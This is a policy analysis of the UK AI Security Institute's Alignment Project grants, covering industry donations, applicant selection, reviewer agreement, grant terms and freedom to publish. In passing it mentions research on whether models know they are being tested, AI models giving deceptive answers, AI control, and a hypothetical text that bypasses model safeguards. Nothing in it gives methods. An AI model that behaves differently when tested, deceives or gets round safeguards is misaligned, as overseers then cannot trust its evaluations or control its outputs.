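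The lab could still come into conflict with its donors, because its mission covers biological threats that AI makes possible. If its scientists found that Claude could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen, they would have to report on a company that supplies up to a third of the lab's resources. The government calls the lab independent but has left the details of the lab's scientific advisory committee for later. The government should publish rules for this situation before it arises.

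People in government and at the companies also know each other well. Reid noted that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser. This is a reason to have people without ties to either side on the advisory committee, though it doesn't show that Anthropic received special treatment.

Reliance on foreign companies is a wider concern. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the earlier donations to questions about digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on. They matter more for a lab that may use American models to respond to a disease outbreak than for a researcher writing a paper on game theory.

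### Safeguards against company influence

AISI could reduce these risks in several ways. It already uses some pooling and publishes some contributions. Blind allocation, a levy and convertible credits would be larger changes.

| Safeguard | How it helps | Position in the Alignment Project | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | No company pays for a researcher's whole project | Partial; CIFAR funded particular teams | One company supplies much of the pool or chooses projects |
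| Blind allocation | Donors and researchers don't know whose money went where | No published arrangement | A company announces which projects it funded |
| Published contributions | Outsiders can see who paid and look for patterns | A figure for OpenAI and a limit for AWS | The funder publishes only a total |
| Levy | Companies can't stop paying because they dislike the findings | None | Companies gain a say in how the money is spent |
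| Convertible credits | Researchers can change supplier | No published arrangement | Teams abandon experiments when one supplier's credits run out |

Pooling works best when the fund doesn't depend heavily on any one donor. AISI could limit each company to 10% of the fund. With that limit on a £27 million fund, it could have accepted only £2.7 million of OpenAI's £5.6 million, and would have had to find the other £2.9 million elsewhere or support about six fewer projects. A simpler change would be to end companies' right to score proposals, which would cost nothing unless a company withdrew in protest.

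Blind allocation is easy with cash, since the AI Security Institute (AISI) could put all the money in one account and pay every researcher from it. It can't work with API credits, because researchers always know whose model they are querying. Blind allocation would also require AISI to change its terms. AISI told applicants that limits on publication could depend on the source of the money, so researchers currently need to know who is paying.

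AISI should at least publish companies' contributions, which takes little effort, but this may not make readers more sceptical. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points to evidence that disclosing a conflict of interest can increase people's trust in a biased expert. Disclosure is more useful for checking the research later. If AISI published who funded each project once the work was finished, someone could compare OpenAI's 12 or so projects with the others, although with so few projects only a large difference would be convincing. Waiting until the end would also let AISI keep the allocation blind during the research.

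A levy would protect the budget better than any voluntary arrangement. A charge of 0.1% on £10 billion of annual sales would raise £10 million a year, whatever the researchers found. Parliament would have to decide which companies should pay and how to count sales made abroad. Researchers would depend less on companies but more on ministers, who could divert the money.

Convertible credits would let a researcher spend a company's donation with one of its competitors. Companies would probably offer less on these terms. If £1 million of credits costs a company £400,000 to provide, making them fully convertible could raise the cost to £1 million. A team that needs only that company's model would be better off with ordinary credits. AISI could compromise by asking for a fifth of each donation in cash. A fifth of AWS's £5 million offer would have provided £1 million for researchers who needed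 to move their work to another supplier.

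## Selecting the projects

More than 800 applicants applied to the Alignment Project, and AISI funded 60 of them. It chose them in two stages, a process it had already set up for the Challenge Fund. It first rejected most applicants based on a short expression of interest. The remaining teams then spent about four weeks improving their proposals with an expert before a separate panel judged them.

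### From research priorities to a decision

AISI published its research priorities when the fund opened on 30 July 2025. *Our priority research areas* required projects to address one of two challenges: preventing AI systems from endangering collective security even if they try to, which researchers call AI control, or designing systems that don't try to. Under these headings, AISI listed questions by discipline, so that economists and psychologists, for example, could find problems in their own fields. The list probably discouraged irrelevant applications, though AISI was willing to consider good ideas that weren't on it.

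Applicants completed an eligibility statement confirming that they were applying on behalf of a university, non-profit or company and had the authority to do so. AISI then checked each organisation's legal registration and finances and looked for signs of fraud. These checks protect the funders' money but do not assess the research.

The main part of the expression of interest was a problem statement of up to 500 words, in which applicants described the problem, why it mattered, how they would solve it and what was new about their approach. They had another 500 words for the timetable and expected results, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work.

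Starting with a short form saves applicants a lot of work. If an expression of interest takes two days to write and a full proposal takes ten more, the 800 applicants, 101 of whom were shortlisted, spent about 2,600 days in total. Full proposals from everyone would have taken 9,600 days. But reviewers may miss a good idea if its author can't explain it in 500 words.

AISI judged the applications on five criteria and says they had to pass all five. The research had to be relevant to alignment or control, feasible within its time and budget, and more than a small step beyond existing work. It also had to produce something other people could use, and the team had to look capable of delivering it.

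Some of these criteria are hard to meet together. The more original an experiment is, the harder it is to show in advance that it will work. Pure theory could evidently win funding despite the demand for usable results. Stanford professor Ben Van Roy won a grant to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned AI system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

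AISI gave each shortlisted team a research sponsor, who advised on the project's scope, methods, risks and budget. This step should catch weaknesses that a team can fix, such as an experiment with no comparison group or a budget that covers one training run when the plan needs six.

The sponsor could not sit on the panel that assessed the finished proposal. AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", because someone who has spent four weeks improving a proposal may want it to win. The panel made recommendations and a Selection Board Panel was to make the final decisions, although individual funders could also apply their own criteria. AISI later described the last stage as an assessment by expert reviewers and a moderation board, which may be the same two bodies under different names.

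### The chances of success

AISI gave the number of applications only as "800+", so any success rate based on it is an upper limit. At most 12.6% of applications reached the second stage. Of the 101 that did, 59% won a grant, so the overall success rate was at most 7.5%. With 850 applications, it would be 7.1%. The Systemic grants were about as competitive, with 20 awards from more than 300 applications, a success rate of at most 6.7%.

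The shortlisted teams also benefited from the money that DSIT announced in February. The original £15 million would have covered only about 33 of them, and the other 68 or so would have spent four weeks on proposals that AISI couldn't afford to fund. A funder that regularly rejects two-thirds of its full proposals should probably shortlist fewer teams.

UK AISI gave itself only five working days for the first stage. Applications closed at the end of 10 September 2025, and it planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September. If each application took 20 minutes to read, reading 800 of them once would take about 267 hours, which is a full week's work for seven people, and reading them twice would take 14 people. Staff could have started during the six weeks that applications were open, but most researchers submit close to a deadline.

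AISI doesn't appear to have published how many people read each application or whether it kept to the date. It told unsuccessful applicants not to expect individual feedback, so about 700 teams had no way to know whether they had misjudged the subject, written a poor summary or narrowly missed the shortlist. Withholding feedback is a reasonable way to save staff time when applicants can revise and try again in another round, but AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

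### Three months between the planned decision and the announcement

DSIT announced the awards on 20 February 2026, 93 days after the last planned date for decisions, 19 November 2025.

The teams probably heard sooner than that. The ELLIS Institute (2026), an AI research centre in Tübingen, Germany, announced on 10 February that three of its researchers had won a grant. DSIT made its own announcement on the last day of an international AI summit in India, so ministers may have waited for a suitable occasion. AISI may also have delayed some decisions until it knew how much the new funders would contribute. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the 93 days AISI spent on decisions without knowing when it notified the winners.

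The wait would have been a problem for a team that needed to hire, even if there was a good reason for it. For example, a researcher might find a suitable postdoctoral colleague whose current job ends in December. She can't offer him a salary until the grant is certain, and by February he may have taken another job. AISI could publish its notification date and the number of winners who withdrew or had to change their team. Several withdrawals or team changes would suggest that the decision came too late.

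### The winners

AISI publishes a full list of the projects, and announcements by AISI and the winners' institutions show some of their range. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reported that Smolin, an economist at the school, had won a grant with Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University. The table shows seven of the projects.

| Researchers or organisation | Based at | Subject | Source |
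|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Non-profit, Canada | An AI system designed to be safe from the start | UK AISI |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Yale and MIT, US | Economics of rules and incentives | UK AISI |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Stanford, US | More predictable training | UK AISI |
| Ben Van Roy | Stanford, US | Mathematical model of misalignment | Stanford MS&E |
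| John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Stanford, US | Data needed to learn people's honest preferences | Stanford MS&E |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Toulouse, France, and Northwestern, US | Economics of trust between people and AI | TSE |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute, Germany | Whether models know they are being tested | ELLIS Institute |

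AISI succeeded in attracting people from outside computer science. The table can't show how evenly it spread the money, because AISI chose to publicise the first three projects and the others come from institutions that announced their grants. Stanford's three entries may be due as much to publicity as to a large share of the grants.

Of CIFAR's four projects, two are in statistics, one is in game theory and one is in physics, all at the universities of Toronto and Alberta. Brooks doesn't make clear whether these four are among AISI's 60 projects.

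Applications came from 42 countries, but the winners came from only eight. That could be chance if most of the other countries sent only one or two applications. If every country had sent at least five, each with the same 7.5% chance of winning, winners should have come from about 14 countries or more. AISI doesn't appear to have published the number of applications from each country, which would show whether researchers in some places did unusually badly. If they did, the cause could be weaker proposals, less experience of writing them in English, or reviewers who trust names they already know.

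### Who can apply

In *How to apply*, the AI Security Institute invited researchers from any "university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide", but its detailed rules required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant period.

This excluded most PhD students from leading a project, because universities usually treat them as students rather than staff. They could still join a team and receive a salary from the grant. If AISI shortlisted a proposal led by an ineligible student, it would ask the team to name an employed colleague as lead rather than reject it. This was sensible, though the student might lose credit for her own idea. The rule also favoured PhD students in Germany and the Netherlands, where many universities employ them, over equally able students in Britain.

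Postdoctoral researchers could also have trouble. AISI recommended between 6 and 24 months for most of the Alignment Project's grants, and the ELLIS Institute's grant lasts two years. A researcher with 18 months left on her contract could not lead a two-year project unless her university extended the contract first. Funders could easily solve this by accepting the university's promise to extend it if she won the grant.

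AISI was more flexible with independent researchers. It said it would usually pair them with a host organisation that could receive and manage the grant, although elsewhere it said only that it might do so, case by case. The host signs the agreement, pays the researcher and bears the risk if the work goes wrong. The application form asked for an organisation's name and registration number, so an independent researcher may have needed help before applying. AISI could make this easier by publishing a list of willing hosts and what they charge.

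AISI welcomed people who were just starting to explore alignment, but told applicants they were less likely to be approved without evidence that they had successfully delivered work in the field. If "the field" meant the applicant's own discipline, an experienced mathematician could provide that evidence, but a software engineer changing careers with a promising idea and no research record probably could not. Funders have good reason to be careful with £450,000, but a £50,000 grant for a few months' work would be a cheaper way to find out whether such a person can do research.

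Companies could apply, but some funders would not support them, and others might ask for shares in return. Selling shares makes little sense for a company that wants to publish a method for everyone to use, because investors need a way to get their money back.

British subsidy law also limits grants to organisations that sell goods or services. AISI warned that such an organisation might be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in such support over three financial years. The limit doesn't affect most universities and charities, but it might affect a small non-profit that sells AI testing to companies, because the law applies based on what an organisation does as well as how it is registered.

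### Whether sponsors help newcomers

A sponsor can tell a newcomer things that an experienced alignment researcher already knows. An economist, for example, may understand incentives very well but know little about how companies train their models. During the four weeks, AISI's staff helped teams improve their plans, budgets and theory of change, which is an explanation of how the research would lead to safer AI. People from other fields probably need the most help with the theory of change.

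But an expert may improve a proposal by making it more like her own work. A nervous applicant has every reason to accept the changes, especially as the sponsor makes a final check before the applicant submits. AISI's published priorities already leaned towards its staff's interests. Much of the alignment section concerned scalable oversight, or supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. AISI said this was because its teams and their collaborators had concentrated on the subject, and asked readers not to treat the extra detail as a sign of importance.

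The independent panel gives applicants limited protection from sponsors' preferences, because sponsors also assessed the expressions of interest after the eligibility checks. At least 699 applications failed before reaching the panel and only 41 failed afterwards, so about 94% of rejections came before the independent assessment. Keeping sponsors off the final panel prevents them from favouring a proposal they helped to write, but it doesn't help applicants whose ideas they disliked at the expression of interest stage in September.

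The published projects suggest that sponsors did not reshape every proposal to match AISI's own research. A physics-inspired training method and the economics of what an AI system should remember both seem some distance from scalable oversight. However, several of the winners are senior professors at famous universities. They may be new to alignment, but they know how to write a grant proposal and are established enough to ignore bad advice.

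AISI has the documents to test this properly. It could compare each team's expression of interest with its full proposal and count how many moved closer to AISI's own subjects. It could also compare teams that had published on alignment with newcomers who had not. If about 59% of the shortlisted teams in each group won funding, the sponsor stage is probably fair to newcomers. If 15% of the experienced teams reached the shortlist but only 5% of the newcomers did, the problem is at shortlisting, and more help from sponsors won't solve it.

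Sponsorship takes a lot of staff time. If sponsors spent three hours a week with each team, 101 teams would need about 1,200 hours over the four weeks, which is equivalent to eight people working full time. AISI has over 100 technical staff, so it can manage this, but those people would otherwise be testing models or doing their own research.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. The study compared 43 reviewers' ratings and comments on 25 applications and found no agreement about which were better. An application's rating seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

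That finding is unusually bleak and comes from a small set of applications. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) found more agreement in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, which re-examined a 2014 experiment in which two committees at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, judged some of the same papers. About half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. The reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not the best ones. Finished papers are easier to judge than plans for future research, so grant reviewers may do worse.

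The NeurIPS figure gives a rough idea of what a second set of reviewers might have done with the Alignment Project's applications. Suppose half of the variation in one reader's scores comes from the proposal and half from the reader. The correlation between two readers is then 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Averaging several readers' scores makes the result more reliable:

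correlation between two groups = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of readers in each group and r is the correlation between two individual readers' scores. If r is 0.5, the correlation between the scores of two groups of three readers is 0.75. If scores also follow a bell curve, the two groups would agree on the following number of winners.

| Stage | Number chosen | Same choices if the second group picked at random | Same choices with one reader each | Same choices with three readers each |
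|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | 101 of 800 | 13 | 36 | 55 |
| Full proposals | 60 of 101 | 36 | 44 | 49 |

These are illustrations, not estimates of how AISI's reviewers performed. They suggest that disagreement between reviewers matters much more at the first stage, where AISI had the least time and information. With one reader per application, a second group of reviewers would have replaced almost two-thirds of the shortlist. At the final stage, a second group would have replaced about a quarter of the winners.

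Extra readers are therefore most valuable at the start. Reading all 800 expressions of interest three times would take 800 hours, compared with 267 for a single reading. A few sponsors could not do that in one week, but the Systemic grants attracted more than 150 outside reviewers, who would each need to read for just over five hours.

### The case for a partial lottery

In a partial lottery, reviewers fund the clearly outstanding proposals, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots for the rest. If AISI's panel had funded 30 of the 101 full proposals outright and rejected 20, a draw for the remaining 30 grants would have given each of the other 51 proposals a 59% chance.

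A lottery among the sound proposals suits reviewers who can spot poor work more reliably than they can rank good work, as the NeurIPS reviewers could. It spares them arguments over rankings that another panel might reverse, and it stops them from choosing the more famous university when two proposals are equally good. Researchers with unusual ideas should benefit too, provided the ideas are sound enough to reach the draw. Because chance alone decides who wins the draw, a funder could later compare winners with losers to see what difference the grants made.

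The main objection to drawing lots is that reviewers' scores may contain useful information about the middle group even when the reviewers disagree, and a lottery would ignore it. This loss could matter in alignment research, where one very good project may be worth more than ten ordinary ones. A lottery might also encourage people to send in many adequate proposals instead of one they have worked on carefully. AISI already allows several distinct applications from the same person, so it would probably need to limit the number per person.

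A minister would also find it harder to justify a draw for a £450,000 grant than for computing time. UKRI already uses a partial lottery to allocate time on Isambard-AI, but a Gateway award is worth about £30,000 at commercial prices, and unsuccessful researchers can apply again. Teams that lost the grant draw would have spent four weeks with a sponsor before a final decision that did not depend on their work.

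For the Alignment Project, a lottery makes more sense at the first stage. AISI could have chosen the best 50 expressions of interest and drawn the other 51 by lot from, say, the next 150. Each of those 150 applicants would have had about a one in three chance of getting a sponsor, and the panel would still have judged every full proposal before anyone received money. Choosing a weak applicant at this stage would waste some of a sponsor's time rather than £450,000. AISI could try this once and see whether the panel rated the teams chosen by lot noticeably lower.

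### Conflicts of interest

AISI published one sentence on conflicts of interest in selection, saying they "will be considered" from the review of expressions of interest onwards. The published guidance doesn't explain what counts as a conflict, who has to declare one, or whether a conflicted person must leave the discussion.

The rule matters because alignment is a small field, and many people qualified to judge a proposal will have worked with the applicant or compete with her. In one public case, the AI Security Institute lists Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, as an expert adviser, and he also founded LawZero, the non-profit that won a grant for its "Scientist AI". AISI named him as LawZero's founder when it announced the award, and DSIT named him as an adviser in its press release about the same round.

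In its public account of the round, AISI doesn't say whether Bengio took part in assessing applications, declared an interest in LawZero's proposal or stepped aside. Under the published guidance, advisers have no vote on individual grants. None of this is evidence that he influenced the award or that LawZero received special treatment.

To handle advisers' conflicts of interest, it would be enough for AISI to publish a recusal rule before the next call opens and then list who stepped aside for each funded project. For a round of 60 awards, that list would fit on two pages. Banning applications from advisers' organisations would also avoid these conflicts, but it would force AISI to choose between good advisers and good applicants.

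## Writing the grant agreement and protecting the freedom to publish

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave winning teams two weeks to sign and return a grant funding agreement, and had warned them that the terms were "typically not negotiable". The agreement determines which costs AISI will pay and when, who can use the results, and how easily the government can end a project. It also affects how safely researchers can publish something the government dislikes.

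DSIT has published an example of the agreement for the Alignment Project grants that it funds itself. Other members of the funding coalition may use different terms. The example looks unfinished, so the signed agreements may differ from it. Many of its cross-references point to a nonexistent "paragraph 0", and someone has left a margin comment asking a colleague whether the list of reasons for ending a grant needs changing.

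Much of the wording probably comes from a standard government template. The Cabinet Office's *Model Grant Funding Agreement (MGFA)* is for all general grants, from basic to high-risk, and the government guidance *Grant Agreements* strongly recommends it as the default. The headings in *Grant Funding Agreement* (2025), a template from November that year, closely match DSIT's. DSIT also used a similar letter for its *Flexible AI Upskilling Fund pilot competition*, an AI training scheme. The use of a general template would explain why the Alignment Project agreement deals carefully with fraud, gifts and terrorist financing but has no clause on research that may be dangerous to publish.

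### Costs and overheads

AISI pays all of a project's eligible costs, mainly the salaries of people working directly on the research, small equipment, software, computing and travel. The host organisation, usually a university, needs records of how much time each person spent on the project. It can't normally claim for anything it committed to pay before the agreement began.

The AI Security Institute's cost guidance allows equipment purchases, but the example agreement prohibits buying "assets", defined to include equipment, unless DSIT has awarded the grant for capital spending. A team that needs a £5,000 workstation should make sure that the grant letter permits it.

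A £200,000 budget for a 12-month project might look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Salaries | £150,000 |
| Overheads at 20% of salaries | £30,000 |
| Computing | £15,000 |
| Travel | £5,000 |
| **Total** | **£200,000** |

Overheads are shared expenses such as rent, IT and the finance office. A host can claim nothing for them, claim a flat 20% of its labour costs, or submit its own calculation. AISI can process a claim at the flat rate much faster because the claim needs no further documents, whereas staff have to check any other figure.

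The flat rate may be too low for a British university. Universities usually calculate a project's full economic cost, which includes a share of their buildings, libraries and administration, and public funders often pay only part of it. UKRI's *Ayrton FAQs* (2024), for example, give a rate of 80% for project partners' minor costs.

If a university's real overheads are 60% of salaries, the project costs £260,000 and a £200,000 grant leaves the university £60,000 short. A funder that paid 80% of the full cost would give it £208,000. The two methods pay the same amount when overheads are £80,000, or about 53% of salaries. The university does better with AISI's flat rate below that level, but above it would do better under the 80% rule or by asking AISI for its actual overheads. Asking for actual overheads would bring this request to £260,000, which is too much for the Challenge Fund but well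 within the Alignment Project's £1 million limit.

### Waiting for the money

The host can claim a month's costs only after it has done the work and paid the bills. It must submit the claim by the tenth working day of the next month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it. The agreement sets no deadline for approval. If approval takes two weeks, the money arrives about two months after the end of the month in which the host spent it.

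The example project spends about £16,700 a month, so the host has spent £50,000 by the end of the third month, just before its first payment arrives. Until the project ends, the host is about £50,000 out of pocket just before each payment. It receives the last of the money two months after the project ends. If DSIT took an extra month to approve each claim, the shortfall would grow to about £67,000.

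A short project makes the problem worse because the host spends the same grant more quickly:

| Length of a £200,000 project | Monthly spending | Most the host must cover | Share of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | £33,300 | £100,000 | 50% |
| 12 months | £16,700 | £50,000 | 25% |
| 24 months | £8,300 | £25,000 | 12.5% |

A large university can cover £50,000 without much trouble. A charity with an annual income of £240,000 and three months' reserves (£60,000) would have £10,000 left for everything else. A new non-profit with no reserves could not take the grant without help. It would need DSIT's written consent to borrow the money, and loan interest is not on AISI's list of eligible costs.

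This is still better than payment at the end of the project, which was the Challenge Fund's original arrangement. AISI dropped it after three months and more than a hundred applications, partly to help smaller organisations with their cash flow. A £50,000 advance would close the remaining gap in the example, if AISI agreed to make an exception. But DSIT can ask for any unspent part back at the end of its financial year on 31 March, which would be awkward for a project that started in February.

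Hosts abroad also have to manage exchange-rate risk. DSIT fixes the grant in pounds even if it pays in another currency. If the pound fell by 5% against the dollar, an American university would lose the equivalent of £10,000 from this budget. Under the agreement, the two sides decide together how to handle large gains or losses, but the university pays the bank charges.

### Reporting and changes to the project

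Under the example agreement, the grant holder reports and DSIT reviews the grant every month. The grant holder's day-to-day contact is the grant manager, a research lead at AISI. AISI told applicants that reporting would depend on the project's size and length, but typically included a monthly call. If each month's report and claim take two days to prepare, a 12-month project needs 24 working days for them, about a tenth of one person's working year.

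Within six months of the end of its own financial year, the host must also give DSIT independent evidence that it spent the grant properly. It can charge the auditor's fee to the grant. It has to keep its records for seven years, and government auditors can inspect them throughout that time.

These are ordinary conditions for public money, but the rules on changing a project are harder to reconcile with research. A grant holder can change the work only if both sides sign a variation, while DSIT can change the scope of the project or the size of the grant by giving "reasonable written notice". After a review, DSIT can also set new targets, demand an improvement plan or end the grant.

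If the first experiment shows in month two that the planned method can't work, a good researcher would switch to another. She would break the agreement if she switched without a signed variation, but continuing with the original method would waste the money. She can ask for the change on the monthly call, so this should be manageable if AISI replies quickly. A better agreement would let her change methods freely as long as the research question and budget stayed the same.

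When the project ends, she submits a final report, and UK AISI checks whether she has achieved the agreed outcomes, which can include papers, code, simulations and prototypes. If she can't finish, AISI holds a formal review and may ask for part of the money back unless she has valid reasons.

### How long a project can last

AISI's documents are inconsistent about project length. The clarification document for applicants recommends 4 to 6 months for projects that AISI funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. AISI's cost guidance is based on every project taking 4 to 6 months, and DSIT's example has spaces for six monthly payments. One applicant asked about a range of 4 to 18 months, and AISI didn't correct it in its answer.

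The difference affects what a team can claim. Software licences, for example, must be proportionate to a project of four to six months, so a strict official could question a 12-month licence for a 12-month project. The right project length also depends on who is funding the team, which AISI may not decide until late in the process. The safest course is to agree the dates in the grant letter, which overrides the other documents.

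Work must begin within three months of the official start date, or DSIT can treat the delay as a breach. A university that takes four months to recruit a postdoctoral researcher should ask for a later start date before it signs. The agreement is with the researcher's employer, so if she moves to another university, AISI ends it rather than transferring the grant.

Organisations that sell goods or services face a £315,000 subsidy limit, but AISI's wording refers only to support already received. A company that has received £150,000 would be under the limit, but a new £200,000 grant would take its total to £350,000, so it should ask whether the new grant counts. DSIT's example is stricter about the work itself, which must be non-commercial. A company that wants to develop a product will probably need to seek funding from the coalition's private investors.

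### Who can use the results

The host owns whatever it creates with the grant, and each side keeps what it owned before. DSIT receives an irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free licence to use the new material. It can pass the licence on, and may publish the material or sell products that contain it "for use by any person".

The recipient could therefore be another university, a foreign government or an AI company. The only stated limit is that DSIT must use the material to support "other projects", a term the agreement doesn't define. OpenAI gains no automatic right to the results by contributing to the fund, at least under DSIT's terms, but DSIT could give it one without consulting the researcher.

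The licence clearly benefits safety. If a team at a British university finds a reliable way to detect when a model is lying, every company that builds models should be able to use it. The university would lose most of its chance to sell the method, since few companies will pay for something the government can give them for free. But taxpayers have already paid for the work, and the fund's purpose is to make AI safer.

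A university that wants a patent should apply before DSIT publishes the invention, because in Britain an invention usually can't be patented once it has been published. The university may have to pay for the application itself, since AISI won't cover patent costs for universities that already receive innovation funding for them.

The licence could also cause disputes because, read literally, it covers all material the host produces during the grant period, including work by departments with no connection to AI. DSIT almost certainly didn't intend this, and another definition treats unrelated work as the host's background property. It would still be sensible to limit the licence to results of the funded project.

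### Ending a grant early

Either side can end the agreement at any time, without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). DSIT's covering letter replaces a three-month notice period with this one.

If the example project's staff are entitled to three months' notice, six weeks' notice of the grant ending would leave the university paying them for about seven weeks after the grant ended. The project spends £12,500 a month on salaries, so this would cost the university roughly £20,000. Under the agreement, DSIT will not cover the cost of ending anyone's employment.

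DSIT can act faster if it decides that the host has, or may have, committed an "event of default", such as fraud, unsatisfactory progress or giving misleading information in the application. It can then suspend, reduce or end the grant, or give the host 30 days to repay everything it has received. If DSIT thinks the host can fix the problem, it must first give the host a reasonable chance to do so.

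The ordinary dispute procedure doesn't help much. Disagreements go first to the grant manager and the project's representative, and after 15 working days to more senior contacts on each side. DSIT judges its own case at both stages. Disputes about DSIT's right to withhold money or end the grant, which matter most to a researcher, don't qualify for the first stage. The host could go to court in England, but a lawsuit over a £200,000 grant might cost a large part of the amount at stake.

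### Publishing, lobbying and criticising the government

Applicants asked the AI Security Institute (AISI) whether they would need approval to publish. AISI replied that any limits would be decided "on a case-by-case basis", depending on the funding source and the type of project. It advised them to clarify the requirements with the funder before releasing results, and to check with their research sponsor if they expected to publish. Nearly all academics expect to publish, so this answer gave them little reassurance.

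DSIT's own agreement is more permissive than that answer suggests. No clause requires approval for a paper or lets officials review one for security risks. For a research grant, the cost of publishing and publicising the results is an eligible expense. The grant manager decides whether a grant counts as research, but it would be hard to argue that an alignment project does not.

| What a grant holder might do | Position under DSIT's example agreement |
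|---|---|
| Publish her results | No approval needed, but she must acknowledge the funding |
| Publish confidential material from AISI | Needs DSIT's written consent |
| Give evidence to a parliamentary committee | Eligible cost |
| Reply to a relevant public consultation | Eligible cost |
| Give ministers independent, evidence-based advice | Eligible cost if it fits the grant's objectives |
| Pay someone to lobby for a new law | Not an eligible cost |
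| Criticise AISI in her own time | No ban, but DSIT could claim that she has damaged its reputation |

The confidentiality clause should cause few problems for a researcher working alone, because it protects information that belongs to DSIT, and her results belong to her university. Joint work with AISI is more complicated. If her AISI adviser supplies unpublished test questions and she mainly finds that they are badly designed, she may need DSIT's consent to show readers why. The two sides should agree before they start what she can publish about anything AISI lends her.

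The lobbying rule restricts how a recipient spends the grant but not what they can say. The government introduced the original clause when Matthew Hancock was Minister for the Cabinet Office. Local Government Lawyer's *Cabinet Office issues guidance on anti lobbying clause and grant agreements* reported him as saying that taxpayers' money should not be "wasted on the farce of government lobbying government". Departments could cancel the remaining payments or reclaim money if a recipient broke the rule. Ministers could consider omitting or qualifying the clause in particular cases.

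Hancock had a point about organisations that use public money mainly to ask for more of it, but good research often supports a change in the law. Suppose a grant holder shows that voluntary testing misses dangerous models. She can charge AISI for writing the paper, presenting it to a select committee and explaining it to civil servants. If she then spends a funded week persuading MPs to vote for compulsory testing, she has probably broken the rule. It is less clear whether she could charge for meeting one MP who has asked for her advice. The agreement gives her some protection in that case, because its list of banned spending doesn't override the activities it expressly allows.

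The clauses on reputation are more worrying. DSIT can declare a default if any director or employee of the host brings DSIT "into disrepute" during the grant. At a university, that may cover 10,000 employees, most of whom will never have heard of the project. The agreement doesn't define disrepute or exempt honest criticism. DSIT can also declare a default if the host takes money from another organisation whose activities are likely to damage DSIT's reputation, though in that case DSIT must act reasonably.

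These clauses are probably meant for fraud and scandal, and a court might well refuse to treat a critical paper as disrepute. There seems to be no public case of DSIT punishing an AISI grant holder for her views. But DSIT could end a grant with 30 working days' notice without mentioning the paper. A researcher who knows this may soften a conclusion without anyone asking her to, especially if colleagues' salaries depend on the grant.

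The researcher does have one useful protection in that the agreement's contents are not confidential, apart from anything exempt under information law, so she could show colleagues most of the terms she signed. DSIT may also publish the whole agreement with sensitive information removed. If it did so for every project, outsiders could see which researchers had accepted extra limits on publication and look for patterns, such as stricter terms for projects that test AISI's own methods.

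### The new name and the choice of subjects

The government has more influence over research when it decides what to fund, and the Haldane principle does not restrict DSIT's choices when it awards grants itself. AISI's calls for proposals covered a narrower range of subjects after it changed its name in February 2025 and ministers adopted a "renewed security focus".

The earlier Systemic grants took a broad view of safety. The AI Security Institute said one aim was to investigate how AI systems interact with their social, economic and technical surroundings. With the later Challenge Fund, the institute turned to cyber-attacks and misuse, arguing that AI failures could disrupt essential services and that people were increasingly trying to manipulate AI systems and bypass their safeguards.

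In mid-2025 AISI revised the fund's priorities to match its own research agenda more closely. The new priorities were safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. AI's wider effects on society, which had been the subject of a whole scheme, became one priority out of four. The Alignment Project was narrower still, with two challenges about AI systems that endanger collective security.

A proposal to investigate whether an AI system wrongly rejects disabled people's benefit claims would have suited the Systemic grants. The researcher could also have applied to the Challenge Fund under societal resilience, or relied on AISI's promise to consider other relevant topics. She would have struggled to present the problem to the Alignment Project as a threat to collective security, even though such a system would not be doing what the public wants.

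Her case is the main objection to the new focus. Discrimination and poor decisions by public bodies already occur, and their victims may have little political power. If the national institute treats safety mostly as preventing attacks and loss of control, researchers who need its money will gradually do the same. The word "security" may also help officials justify secrecy.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the grants narrowly focused. AISI's staff know most about testing advanced models, and £5 million spread across every kind of harm would do little about any one of them. Other public funders can support research on discrimination, but few have the expertise to judge a proposal on AI control.

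It is hard to know how much the change of name affected what AISI funds. AISI let all 20 Systemic projects continue, and those grants had already covered cyber-attacks and deepfakes. The Alignment Project would have been fairly technical whatever the institute was called. A second phase of the Systemic grants would have been the clearest test, because comparing the two calls would have shown which subjects AISI had dropped.

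A future change in government policy could affect existing grants as well as new ones. Under DSIT's example agreement, officials can alter a project's scope by written notice, so a new minister's priorities could change a team's project halfway through. AISI could rule this out by promising that a change in policy would never be grounds for altering a project that has already started.

### Holding back dangerous findings

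Some results should not be published in full straight away. A grant holder might discover a short piece of text that bypasses the safeguards of several leading models. If she published it immediately, criminals could use it before the developers could respond. She might also find that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and her evidence could include the instructions.

DSIT's example agreement handles such cases badly for both sides. It requires the host to obey export control law, which restricts the transfer of some sensitive technology, but gives officials no specific power to delay a dangerous paper. They could only object informally or threaten to end the grant. The researcher has no right to be told why they object and no independent person to consult about the objection. There is also a risk that DSIT could use the licence to publish the dangerous material itself.

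Giving officials a general power to withhold "sensitive" research would fix the first problem but make the second worse, because almost any embarrassing result about AI can be called a security risk. A paper showing that AISI's tests miss a fifth of deceptive answers might help a bad actor choose a model, but it would mainly help the public judge AISI.

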